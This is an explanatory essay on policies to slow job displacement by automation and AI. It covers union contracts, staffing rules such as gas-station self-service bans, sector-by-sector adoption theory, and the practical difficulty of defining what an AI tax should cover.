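Hollywood's 2023 contracts limit AI by controlling pay and credit. Under the Writers Guild of America's terms, AI cannot count as a writer, and studios cannot lower a writer's pay or credit because they supplied an AI draft. Studios must tell writers when material they provide is AI-generated, and cannot require writers to use AI. The contract also generally requires a minimum of three to six writers for a television series, depending on the number of episodes, unless one person writes the whole season.

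The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a contract that requires studios to get an actor's consent before creating or using a digital replica of her. If a studio uses a replica it made while employing an actor on a film, it generally has to pay her for the days she would otherwise have worked. This adds the worker's wage to the cost of the machine in the adoption condition, so a replica is worthwhile only if it saves something else, such as travel or a reshoot, or does what the actor could not. The contract also stops studios from using replicas of extras to get around the minimum number of extras they must hire.

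Actors have less protection against synthetic performers, which are invented characters that do not reproduce any particular actor. A studio must notify the union and bargain over their use, but there is no actor it can keep paying. Before the 2026 negotiations, SAG-AFTRA's negotiators discussed a fee for using synthetic performers, which journalists called the "Tilly tax" after an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood. Such a fee would be a per-task charge that a union collects.

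The writers' 2023 contract ran until May 1, 2026 and the actors' until June 30, and both unions began negotiating successors early in 2026. Neither contract binds companies that have not signed it, so an independent producer can use AI for a whole film. Employment in Hollywood fell after 2023 because studios ordered fewer shows and moved production elsewhere, which makes it hard to tell how many jobs the AI terms protected.

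Self-checkout machines in supermarkets replace cashiers partly with the customer's own labor. In 2025, Long Beach, California, passed an ordinance that requires large grocery stores and drugstores to have one employee with no other duties for every three self-checkout stations. The ordinance also limits self-checkout to 15 items and requires at least one staffed lane. The city presented it as a measure against theft and violence, while the grocery workers' union also wanted more staff.

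Suppose an attendant costs a store $24 an hour. If she previously watched six machines, the rule's limit of three doubles the cost of supervision from $4 to $8 an hour per machine. Some chains responded by closing their self-checkout lanes in the city, which sent customers back to cashiers. Only the chains' staffing records would show whether they hired more cashiers or let the lines grow.

### Who pumps the gas

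New Jersey has banned self-service gasoline since 1949, long enough for researchers to measure the ban's effects. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) explains that larger stations petitioned for the ban to avoid competition. They cited safety and jobs, and pumps were riskier then than they are now. Oregon passed a similar ban in 1951.

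Twenty-three states had banned self-service gas stations by 1968, according to *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market* (Johnson and Romeo, 2000). By 1992, only New Jersey and Oregon still had bans, and most drivers elsewhere had switched to pumping their own gas.

#### Effects on jobs and prices

Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, studied Census records of individual gas stations from 1977 to 1992. Where self-service was banned, fewer than 5% of pumps offered it, compared with 70% elsewhere over the whole period. The few exceptions may have been reporting errors or stations that served private fleets. The bans therefore prevented almost all self-service while they were in force.

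To measure the effect on jobs, Basker and colleagues compared employment per gallon sold at full-service and self-service stations. They adjusted for convenience stores and repair shops, which need their own staff. In their preferred estimate, a station that sells 700,000 gallons a year needs four attendants for full service and three for self-service. The difference is only one job because self-service stations still needed someone to take payment. Card readers at the pump were rare until after the period studied, so a ban on self-service may protect more jobs per station today.

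In 2018 Oregon allowed drivers to pump their own gasoline in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. *Self-service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) uses this change to estimate what the ban had cost drivers. According to Melo's summary for the Cato Institute, the study compared daily prices in these counties with prices in the rest of the state from 2016 to 2019. Prices fell by an average of 4.4 cents a gallon where self-service was allowed. Johnson and Romeo had earlier estimated that the bans raised stations' margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon.

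#### The cost of keeping an attendant

These estimates give an approximate cost per job. If a ban keeps one more attendant at a station that sells 700,000 gallons a year, and raises the price by 4.4 cents a gallon, the station's customers pay an extra $30,800 a year for that job. Johnson and Romeo's range of 3 to 5 cents gives $21,000 to $35,000.

A different calculation gives a similar answer. The Oregon Office of Economic Analysis's *Self Service Gas and Taxes* (2012) calculated that Oregon's gas stations would have had 2,407 fewer employees if they had employed as many people per resident as stations in neighboring Washington. Oregon drivers buy roughly 1.5 billion gallons a year, so 4.4 cents a gallon comes to $66 million a year, or about $27,400 per job.

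Both figures combine data from different years. The second also depends on the assumption that the ban explains the entire staffing gap with Washington, but some of that gap may come from bigger shops or more customers. Melo's price estimate comes from rural counties, and he expects a larger effect in cities, where wages are higher. A larger effect would raise the cost per job unless city stations also kept more attendants per gallon.

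The average gas-station worker earned about $14,000 a year in 1992 dollars, or roughly $25,000 at 2018 prices. Drivers therefore pay about a fifth more per job than the worker earns, though they also get their gas pumped for them. The ban on self-service adds 46 cents to a typical purchase of 10.5 gallons. Many drivers might gladly pay that, but stations could sell them full service without a ban. The ban also makes drivers pay who would rather save the 46 cents.

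The ban helped small businesses less, though it was also meant to protect them. Johnson and Romeo found that it gave smaller outlets little protection and slowed the spread of stations with convenience stores. Vandegrift and Bisti found that New Jersey's ban led to smaller stations with fewer pumps.

#### Why one state ended its ban and the other did not

Oregon relaxed its ban on self-service gas in steps, first for rural counties at night, then at any hour. It allowed self-service statewide on August 4, 2023, according to Fortune (2023). A labor shortage during the pandemic had strengthened the case for change. News 12 New Jersey's *New Oregon law leaves New Jersey as final state* reports that under the new law, a station may not have more self-service pumps than full-service ones and must charge the same price at both. A union representing workers at grocery store fuel stations predicted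 job losses.

Under the equal-price rule, drivers no longer get a discount for pumping their own gas, so more of them will probably choose an attendant. When drivers still pump their own, the station keeps the saving unless competition forces it to lower its price at every pump.

In January 2026, New Jersey legislators introduced another bill to repeal the state's ban on self-serve gas (LegiPlex, *New Jersey Senate Bill S1047*, 2026), but such bills have made little progress. Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push* reports that Assembly Speaker Craig Coughlin refuses to allow a vote and warns that repeal would eliminate "thousands and thousands of jobs". The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas* reports that then-governor Phil Murphy said in 2019 that trying to end the ban would be "political suicide".

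### The case for moving one sector at a time

Economic theory offers a different reason for treating industries separately. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that can be used across the economy but may do serious harm. It argues for delay because the harm is uncertain and may be irreversible. Ordinary job losses have no special role in the argument, although the paper mentions mass unemployment as one possible disaster.

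In the model, nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. If one does, some sectors that have already adopted the technology cannot switch back. Waiting is therefore valuable, because a sector that has not yet adopted the technology can still avoid the damage.

Let the old technology produce one unit of output in a sector and the new one Q units. In the version where the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

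Q − 1 > μλη × [1/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)Q/(ρ − g₁)].

The left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The damage would be δ times the sector's output with the new technology. ρ is the discount rate, and the two technologies improve at rates g₀ and g₁. The part in brackets is the total future loss from being stuck with the harmful technology.

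Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The discount rate is 4%, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and damage ranges from one to five times output. After 20 years without a disaster, the new technology produces about 13% more than the old. A sector where damage would equal output should then switch, because its expected loss of about 11% is smaller than that gain, while a sector where damage would be twice output should wait, because its expected loss is about 27%.

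By the same formula, about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years and 78% after 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The formula gives a longer delay when progress is faster because a more capable technology would also do more damage.

In this model, firms adopt AI too early because they ignore part of the harm to others. The government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected harm that firms in that sector ignore. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but cannot change which sectors adopt first, which matters if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable.

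Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" for cases where taxing each sector separately is impractical. Sectors with low potential harm may use the technology freely, while those with high potential harm must wait until a set date. They prove that some version of this policy is better than leaving firms alone. It requires a government to know roughly which sectors are dangerous, but not to calculate a tax for each.

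The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. This is doubtful for driverless trucks, whose rare failures may appear only after millions of miles on public roads. Gans (2024) also studies how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. If people learn about harm mainly from use, a small, supervised deployment that the government can stop would be better than a complete ban, which postpones the evidence that would justify lifting it. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves suggest further research on experiments in a few sectors.

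None of this supports a permanent rule to keep gas-station attendants or train conductors. Replacing them is a familiar risk, and a firm could hire people again if it went badly. The argument for a rule is stronger if an industry would stop training people, because society could then lose a skill before discovering that the skill was still needed.

### Safety, incumbents and relocation

When a machine is safer than the workers it would replace, a rule that slows its deployment leads to more deaths. Waymo researchers estimated that over about 57 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The company has an interest in the result, but the difference is large.

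Driverless trucks have no comparable record yet. About 5,500 people died in US crashes involving large trucks in 2023. If driverless trucks would prevent a tenth of these deaths once they were everywhere, a year's delay at that point would result in about 550 more deaths. A delay in the first years would result in far fewer, because few trucks could be driverless then anyway. Requiring a human operator would still allow the safer driving system, but it would remove the wage savings that pay for it.

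Phased permits fit the safety evidence better than a permanent operator requirement because the government can relax them as evidence shows that the vehicles are safe. For the same reason, they protect jobs less reliably. A union that defends a staffing rule on safety grounds may lose the rule once the machine becomes safer than a person, and the same risk applies to professional licenses.

Another objection is that existing businesses use these rules to keep out competitors. New Jersey's larger gas stations did so in 1949, although they cited safety and jobs. Existing workers can benefit too, as port workers do from staffing guarantees that shippers and their customers pay for. But these rules can also help newcomers. A gas station that must have attendants has to replace those who leave, and the job needs little training. Payments to existing staff do not keep entry-level work open.

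How easily people and companies can avoid a rule by going elsewhere depends on the work it covers. Drivers rarely cross a state line to save 4 cents a gallon on gas. Developers of self-driving trucks moved more easily, and Kodiak, based in Mountain View, had to test outside California for years. Film production can move abroad, and some cargo can use another port. A staffing rule for office work such as processing insurance claims would be the easiest to avoid.

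Supporters can reply that these rules are visible, local and reversible. An inspector can count the people in a locomotive cab or beside a row of checkout machines, though a remote operator is harder to check. Because the rules apply to one place or industry, a mistake does limited damage, and researchers can compare the results with other places. Melo could measure what Oregon's ban cost only because the state partially repealed it.

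The weakest of these claims is that the rules are easy to reverse. A legislature can repeal a rule in a day, and most of the states that banned self-service gasoline in 1968 had repealed their bans by 1992, but Oregon took 72 years. Repeal can be slow because attendants know they would lose their jobs, while each driver would save only a few dollars a month. If a rule expired unless the legislature renewed it, its supporters would have to win a new vote to keep it.

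## Defining what is taxed or restricted

Taxing AI usually requires deciding what counts as automation, and so does enforcing a law under which employers report whether AI caused a layoff. An inspector can enforce a rule on train crews without making that decision. Lawmakers who want to slow replacement need to know whether a machine is doing work that a firm would otherwise pay a person to do. Invoices and payroll records don't show this, because it depends on what the firm would have done without the machine. Governments therefore have to measure something else, such as tokens or layoffs, and accept some errors.

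### One product in two firms

Two law firms could buy the same AI model at the same price and on the same terms. One gives it to its associates, who draft contracts faster and take on more clients, while the other gives it to its partners and stops hiring associates. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) contrast a law firm that hires fewer associates with a call center that replaces its staff with chatbots, which they consider a fairly clear case of replacement.

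Even in customer service, a product clearly replaces workers only if the staff shrinks. Suppose a vendor sells a package that answers 60% of customers' queries by itself and suggests replies to staff for the rest. It costs 50 cents per query. A utility and an online retailer both buy it. Each firm has 100 agents, and each agent costs $50,000 and answers 10,000 queries a year. The suggested replies improve the agents' answers but don't save them time.

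The utility still gets a million queries a year, so it now needs only 40 agents and cuts 60 jobs. The retailer uses the savings to expand, its sales and queries triple, and it needs 120 agents. The package replaces people at the utility, while the retailer's agents answer more queries than before.

In Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, the economist Spencer Bastani said that this distinction is hard to draw in practice. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor, suggested that it could become easier as AI agents act more independently. Independence is easier to observe, since a log can record whether a person approved each reply. But it doesn't distinguish the retailer from the utility, because the package works just as independently for both.

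### Seven proxies

| Proxy | Who can observe it | What it wrongly includes | What it misses | An easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robots | Inspectors, equipment sellers | Robots doing work that people never did | Software | Redesign the machine |
| AI software | Software sellers | Tools that assist staff | Software that firms write themselves | Bundle or rename it |
| Tokens | AI companies | Tools that assist staff | Models that firms run in-house | Switch to an in-house model |
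| Computing power | Data center operators | Research, film streaming | Small, efficient models | Compute abroad |
| AI revenue | AI companies | Tools that assist staff | Free and in-house AI | Shift the price to another product |
| Layoffs | Employers, unemployment offices | Layoffs due to lost sales | Jobs that firms never fill | Wait for people to leave |
| Payroll relative to sales | Tax authorities | Outsourcing, higher prices | New firms, if the tax depends on change | Merge with a labor-intensive firm |

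To apply these to the example, suppose each query uses one watt-hour of electricity and 5,000 tokens, which the vendor buys from an AI company at $5 per million. Both firms began with $50 million in sales and a $10 million payroll, half of it for agents. As the retailer grows, it also hires warehouse and office staff, which raises its payroll to $15 million.

| Measure | Utility | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
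| Change in agents | −60 | +20 |
| Physical robots | None | None |
| Spending on AI software | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Tokens | 5 billion | 15 billion |
| Electricity for computing | 1,000 kWh | 3,000 kWh |
| AI company's revenue | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Layoffs | 60, or none if it waits | None |
| Payroll relative to sales | From 20% to 14% | From 20% to 10% |

Neither firm has a robot, so counting robots doesn't distinguish them. Of the other six measures, only layoffs suggest that the utility, which cut 60 jobs, automated more. The other five suggest that the retailer did, and a tax based on any of them would cost the retailer more than it would cost the utility.

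A per-task tax would get this right if officials could count the tasks that moved from people to machines. The utility moved 600,000 queries from people to software. At the retailer, software answers 1.8 million queries, but people also answer 200,000 more than before. Officials can count the 1.8 million in the package's logs, but they cannot tell whether the retailer would have hired 180 more agents to answer those queries without the package.

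### Robots, software and bundles

The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that a government could count the machines. "What counts as one robot?" he asked Bloomberg Government, adding that "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble." This is a strong objection to a fixed charge per robot or token, because a seller can often combine two units into one. A tax on the price doesn't depend on the count, though officials still have to decide which sales are of AI. Holtz-Eakin would rather keep taxing income and consumption, which avoids the problem but does little to slow replacement.

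Some supporters of a robot tax would limit it to machines that are easy to recognize. *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'* (Angelo, 2026) describes a proposal by Zak Kidd, the founder of a technology firm, to charge businesses for each task that a humanoid robot takes over from a worker. Kidd's example is a hotel that replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a $2-an-hour robot. He would exempt AI software because it is hard to tell where the AI's work stops and a person's begins. His tax would not cover either of the customer-service packages, and a hotel could avoid it by using a cleaning machine that doesn't look like a person.

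A tax on AI software encourages sellers to shift part of the software's price onto untaxed products. Suppose a vendor sells a utility an AI package for $500,000 a year and a customer database for $400,000 a year. If the vendor instead charges $50,000 for the package and $850,000 for the database, the utility's total bill before tax stays the same, but a 3% tax on the package falls from $15,000 to $1,500.

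About two dozen US states follow a sales tax agreement under which the whole of such a bundle is generally taxable unless the taxable part makes up 10% or less of the price. If a legislature used this rule and taxed only access to the AI model, the package would not be taxed, because the $25,000 the vendor pays for tokens is 5% of the package's price. If the tokens made up just over 10% of the price, the whole package would be taxed.

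U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a stronger remedy in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would take half the stock of large AI companies for a public fund, so its purpose is to share AI's profits, not to slow automation, but it still has to define an AI company. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that these companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else. That would make it harder to shift prices between products, but a software company that has built AI into everything it sells would have little to separate.

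The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, data centers, computing equipment or advanced robotics. It counts companies under common control as one, so they cannot avoid the threshold by splitting up. AI services include only models whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters can answer many routine customer queries, but it would fall below this computing threshold. It trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold every year as training methods improve, but a model can replace a customer-service agent without being among the most advanced.

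In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) call most such definitions brittle because a firm can fall just outside them by making a small change to its system. The developer is also hard to identify when one company trains a model, another adapts it with further training, and a third builds it into a product. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act covers firms that modify large models, so a vendor that retrained one for customer service could owe the tax. A rival that got the same behavior from long written instructions might not owe it, unless selling its product counted as selling access to the model.

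Faivre and Cen suggest instead taxing any firm that advertises its product as AI, which would also discourage exaggerated claims. This might work for companies that need the AI label to attract investors. But the utility buys the package because it answers queries, and would probably still buy it if the vendor called it "automatic service".

### Tokens and computing power

Wamhoff and colleagues point out that AI companies count tokens differently from one another and can change how they count. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which favors a token tax, adds that the count also depends on the language. If a model divides Thai into twice as many tokens as English, a fixed charge per token makes a Thai call center pay twice as much per query as an English-language one.

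One proposal for taxing tokens would set different rates for different kinds of models and languages. If auditors could not verify a company's count, they would tax it on the average number of tokens that such a model uses per run, much as Norway taxes some oil at a standard price. This would limit the gain from underreporting. But a company could lower its tax by combining several customers' questions into one run, and a regulator would still need to know which model had answered them. Cloud companies could check the reports of AI companies that rent computers from them, but some AI companies own their computers.

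Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to computing operations as a measure of the work AI displaces. If a developer makes its model twice as efficient, a tax on operations falls by half, even though the model produces the same text. But newer models often use more tokens for the same work, so a tax with a fixed rate per token would rise even if no additional work moved from people to machines.

Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would exempt AI that businesses buy from other businesses, so their tax would not cover the customer-service package. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge in Brookings' *Future tax policy* that a good AI tax has to distinguish final services from productive investment. This boundary can also be unclear, as when a freelance designer uses one subscription for both client work and holiday planning.

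Taxes on computing power require officials to identify AI data centers. The Tax Foundation describes a bill that covers facilities where AI accounts for at least 20% of use. An operator could stay below that share by spreading AI work over more buildings. Taxing every data center would prevent this but would also tax computing unrelated to AI.

### In-house models and foreign suppliers

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers buys no tokens. According to Gradient Flow's *Your AI bill is a tax on scale*, such models can be much cheaper for high-volume work, including customer support, once a company has paid the engineering costs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that companies with large token bills are already looking for ways to send easy queries to cheaper models, and that Chinese open models offer another way to save.

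A higher tax adds more to this incentive. A vendor with 100 customers the size of the utility spends $2.5 million a year on tokens. A 3% tax would add $75,000, which is too little to hire one experienced engineer in many US cities. A 100% tax would add $2.5 million, enough to hire several engineers and rent servers. Faivre and Cen may therefore be right that a low tax would drive few firms to build their own AI.

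They suggest combining the token tax with a tax on data centers to cover in-house AI. Because a company pays no market price for its own computing, the second tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit of use. Irwin and colleagues discuss registering advanced chips and monitoring how firms use them. A registry could show that the utility owned a rack of AI chips, but not whether it used them to answer customers or to forecast electricity demand. Smaller models also run on ordinary computers that nobody would register.

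Foreign suppliers are easier to tax if they sell AI directly. European businesses that buy services from abroad generally report the value-added tax themselves, and the United States could likewise require the utility to report a tax on AI if its vendor were in Ireland. This would not work if the utility closed its call center and hired a company in the Philippines that used the same package, because the utility would then be importing customer service, with AI as one of many inputs. The European Union faces a similar problem when it charges for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, but officials can compare emissions per ton of steel, while there is no standard measure of the AI used to answer a phone call.

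Taxes on domestic computing are weaker still, because the vendor could use a model that runs abroad. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that these taxes would not slow AI worldwide.

### Attrition and firms that never hired

A layoff tax would apply to the utility only if it laid agents off instead of waiting for them to leave. If 30% of its agents leave each year and it hires no replacements, it would go from 100 agents to 40 in about two years and seven months without any layoffs. A charge of $7,650 per layoff, one year's payroll tax on a $50,000 salary, would cost the utility $459,000 if it dismissed 60 agents at once. The package saves it $2.5 million a year, so it would probably dismiss them and pay the charge. A charge high enough to prevent the layoffs would encourage it to wait for agents to leave. Limiting the charge to AI layoffs would also require proof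 that AI caused them, which employers have so far avoided admitting on New York's notices.

A layoff tax would also miss a new competitor that opened with 40 agents and the package. Wamhoff and colleagues consider a law that lists types of work people could do and taxes any firm that uses machines for them. Such a tax would treat old and new firms alike, but they expect Congress to have trouble writing the list, and ideas about which jobs people should do keep changing.

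A tax on firms with low payrolls relative to sales would reach the new firm without a list. It would also fall on oil refineries and wholesalers, whose payrolls were small relative to sales long before AI. A government could instead compare each firm with its industry's average, but as the whole industry automated, the average would fall and so would the tax. Measuring payroll against value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) would be fairer to wholesalers. But a firm that earned more from a successful brand would still appear to have automated. The 1940 plan for a labor differential tax had the same flaw.

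### Boundaries that tax officials have tried to police

#### Washington State's human-effort test

Washington State charged sales tax on "digital automated services", which are electronic services that use software, but exempted those that involved primarily human effort. Only effort made after a customer's request counted toward the exemption.

After a rule change recorded by the Washington State Legislature (2013), officials considered people's share of the time and of the direct cost to decide whether a service was taxable. Justia's *Washington Administrative Code* gives the example of a company that automatically searches the web for harmful statements about its clients, then has employees contact the websites. If people account for 20% of the time and 60% of the cost, the average is 40%, which is below half, so the service is taxable.

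Companies contested the boundary. Sales Tax Institute's *Taxpayer Providing Digital Certificates Does Not Qualify for Human Effort Exclusion* describes a seller of website security certificates that had to pay the tax even though its employees checked customers' identities by hand. The research company Gartner also argued that its product was mainly human work, but Aprio reports that a court treated its searchable library as an automated service. In a case close to the customer-service example, LexBlog's *Account Access Services Are Taxable Digital Automated Services in Washington* (2022) describes a taxable phone system that let customers look up accounts and activate credit cards, and passed other callers to an agent.

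The test has a worse problem for anyone who wants to slow replacement, because it can count a largely automated service as human effort. Suppose a contractor runs the utility's whole service with the package and 40 agents. The agents account for $2 million of the $2.5 million in direct costs, or 80%. If the package spends one minute on each query it answers alone, the agents also account for about 89% of the time. The average is 84%, so the service would have counted as human effort, although software answers most of the queries and 60 people have lost their jobs. Cheaper and faster software would raise that average further.

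Washington repealed the exemption in October 2025, except for sales between related companies. Officials then had to separate automated services from ordinary professional work. Under the Department of Revenue's *Interim guidance statement regarding changes made by ESSB 5814 to DAS exclusions* (2025), a lawyer who uses internal software to draft a will for $1,000 sells an untaxed legal service. If the client drafts the will on the firm's platform and a lawyer revises it for $500, the sale is taxable. A $200 AI answer to a legal question is also taxable, even if it includes a 15-minute talk with a lawyer when the AI fails.

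Under these rules, a law firm could replace its junior lawyers with an internal AI tool and charge its clients no sales tax, as long as the clients couldn't use the tool themselves. The firm would owe tax only on its purchase of the tool. Higgins (2026) wrote in September in *Washington's Expanded Definition of Digital Automated Services* that the treatment of AI services with human review was still unclear and that businesses were waiting for permanent guidance.

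For some other services, Washington State listed what is taxable. According to the Washington Research Council's *The perils of rushing tax policy*, background checks are taxed as investigation services but forensic accounting is not, and additions to the list apply only to future sales. A similar list of AI products would let sellers know in advance which products are taxed, but each new product would be exempt until officials added it.

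#### Software sales and digital services taxes

Sales tax on software has also depended on details that have little to do with what the software does. For years California taxed ready-made programs on a disk but not the same programs when customers downloaded them. Sellers could avoid the tax, at no loss to buyers, by offering downloads instead of disks.

Digital services taxes show that a tax can raise money even when what it covers is only roughly defined. In 2020 the United Kingdom introduced a 2% tax on large companies' revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The companies had to estimate which revenue came from British users. The tax raised £358 million in its first year, about 30% more than the government had forecast. It helped that a few large companies owed most of it, so officials could examine each one closely. A tax on the biggest AI companies would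 have the same advantage over a tax on every firm that used their products.

The United States threatened tariffs against countries with digital services taxes because many of the taxed companies were American, and Canada abandoned its tax in June 2025. Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure on token taxes and suggest that countries adopt them together.

### Reporting, credits and rough accuracy

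One response is to collect better data. US employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. If they did, officials could see that the number of agents at the utility fell from 100 to 40, regardless of how the agents left. The data still wouldn't show why they left, or include the jobs that a new competitor never created.

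Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, propose recording the owner, location, tasks and computing use of every AI agent and robot above a certain size. A statistical model would estimate the probability that the AI had reduced human working hours, and each firm's tax rate would depend on a base rate and nine other factors, including training and market concentration. They outline how to test the system but have not yet used it to collect a tax. Its probability estimates would depend on finding firms that resemble the one being assessed but don't use AI, which will become rare if AI spreads. Firms would also have good reason to dispute all nine factors.

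Another response is to tax all AI alike and reward employment separately. With a 3% tax on the package, the utility owes $15,000 and the retailer $45,000. If the government also pays $1,000 a year for each agent a company employs, the utility receives $40,000 and the retailer $120,000. When the utility cuts 60 jobs, it loses $60,000 a year in credits, so the credit discourages replacement four times as strongly as the tax. Officials don't have to classify the AI to pay the credit. But a $1,000 credit lowers the cost of an agent by only 2%, and a larger credit for all workers would cost as much as a large payroll tax cut.

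Faivre and Cen also defend a uniform rate as a second-best choice when officials cannot measure the harm in each case. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, the corrective tax is 30% of the wage, which would be $1.50 for each of the 600,000 queries that the utility moved, or $900,000. A uniform charge of 37.5 cents on every query the package answered alone, at both firms, would raise the same total. The utility, which cut jobs, would pay $225,000, a quarter of the corrective tax, and the retailer would pay $675,000 even though it added jobs.

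Misclassification costs little at a 3% rate and is easy to tolerate in a tax meant to raise revenue. It matters much more at the higher rates needed to delay replacement for a long time, because it could determine whether the retailer expands at all.

### How much classification each instrument needs

The table ranks the instruments by how much classification they require, from least to most. The order reflects how hard each rule is to apply, not how well it works.

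| Instrument | What officials have to establish |
|---|---|
| Payroll tax cut or hiring credit | Who is an employee, and sometimes their age or starting date |
| General notice requirement or layoff tax | Whether the employer ended the job, and when |
| Minimum staffing rule | Which operation it covers and how many people are working |
| Occupational license | Which tasks belong to the occupation and who did them |
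| Tax on robots or equipment | Whether the machine is one of the listed types |
| Tax on tokens, computing or AI revenue | What counts as AI, who owes the tax and where the customer is |
| Product license for a particular use | What the product does and how each buyer uses it |
| Tax or disclosure duty for AI layoffs | Whether AI caused the job loss |
| Per-task tax, or Gates's payroll tax on machine labor | Whether a person would have done the task, and at what wage |

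Payroll tax cuts come first because officials don't have to identify AI or its effects. The per-task tax, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend on theoretical grounds, comes last because it depends most on what would have happened without the machine.

A staffing rule would be harder to define for a call center than for a train, because requiring one agent per 10,000 queries would lead to arguments about what counts as a query. A government could instead regulate the service customers receive. In December 2025 Spain approved a law that lets customers of large companies ask for a person and limits how long they wait on the phone. Officials can test compliance by calling the company, without knowing what software it uses. Such a rule would protect call center agents' jobs only to the extent that customers ask to speak to a person.
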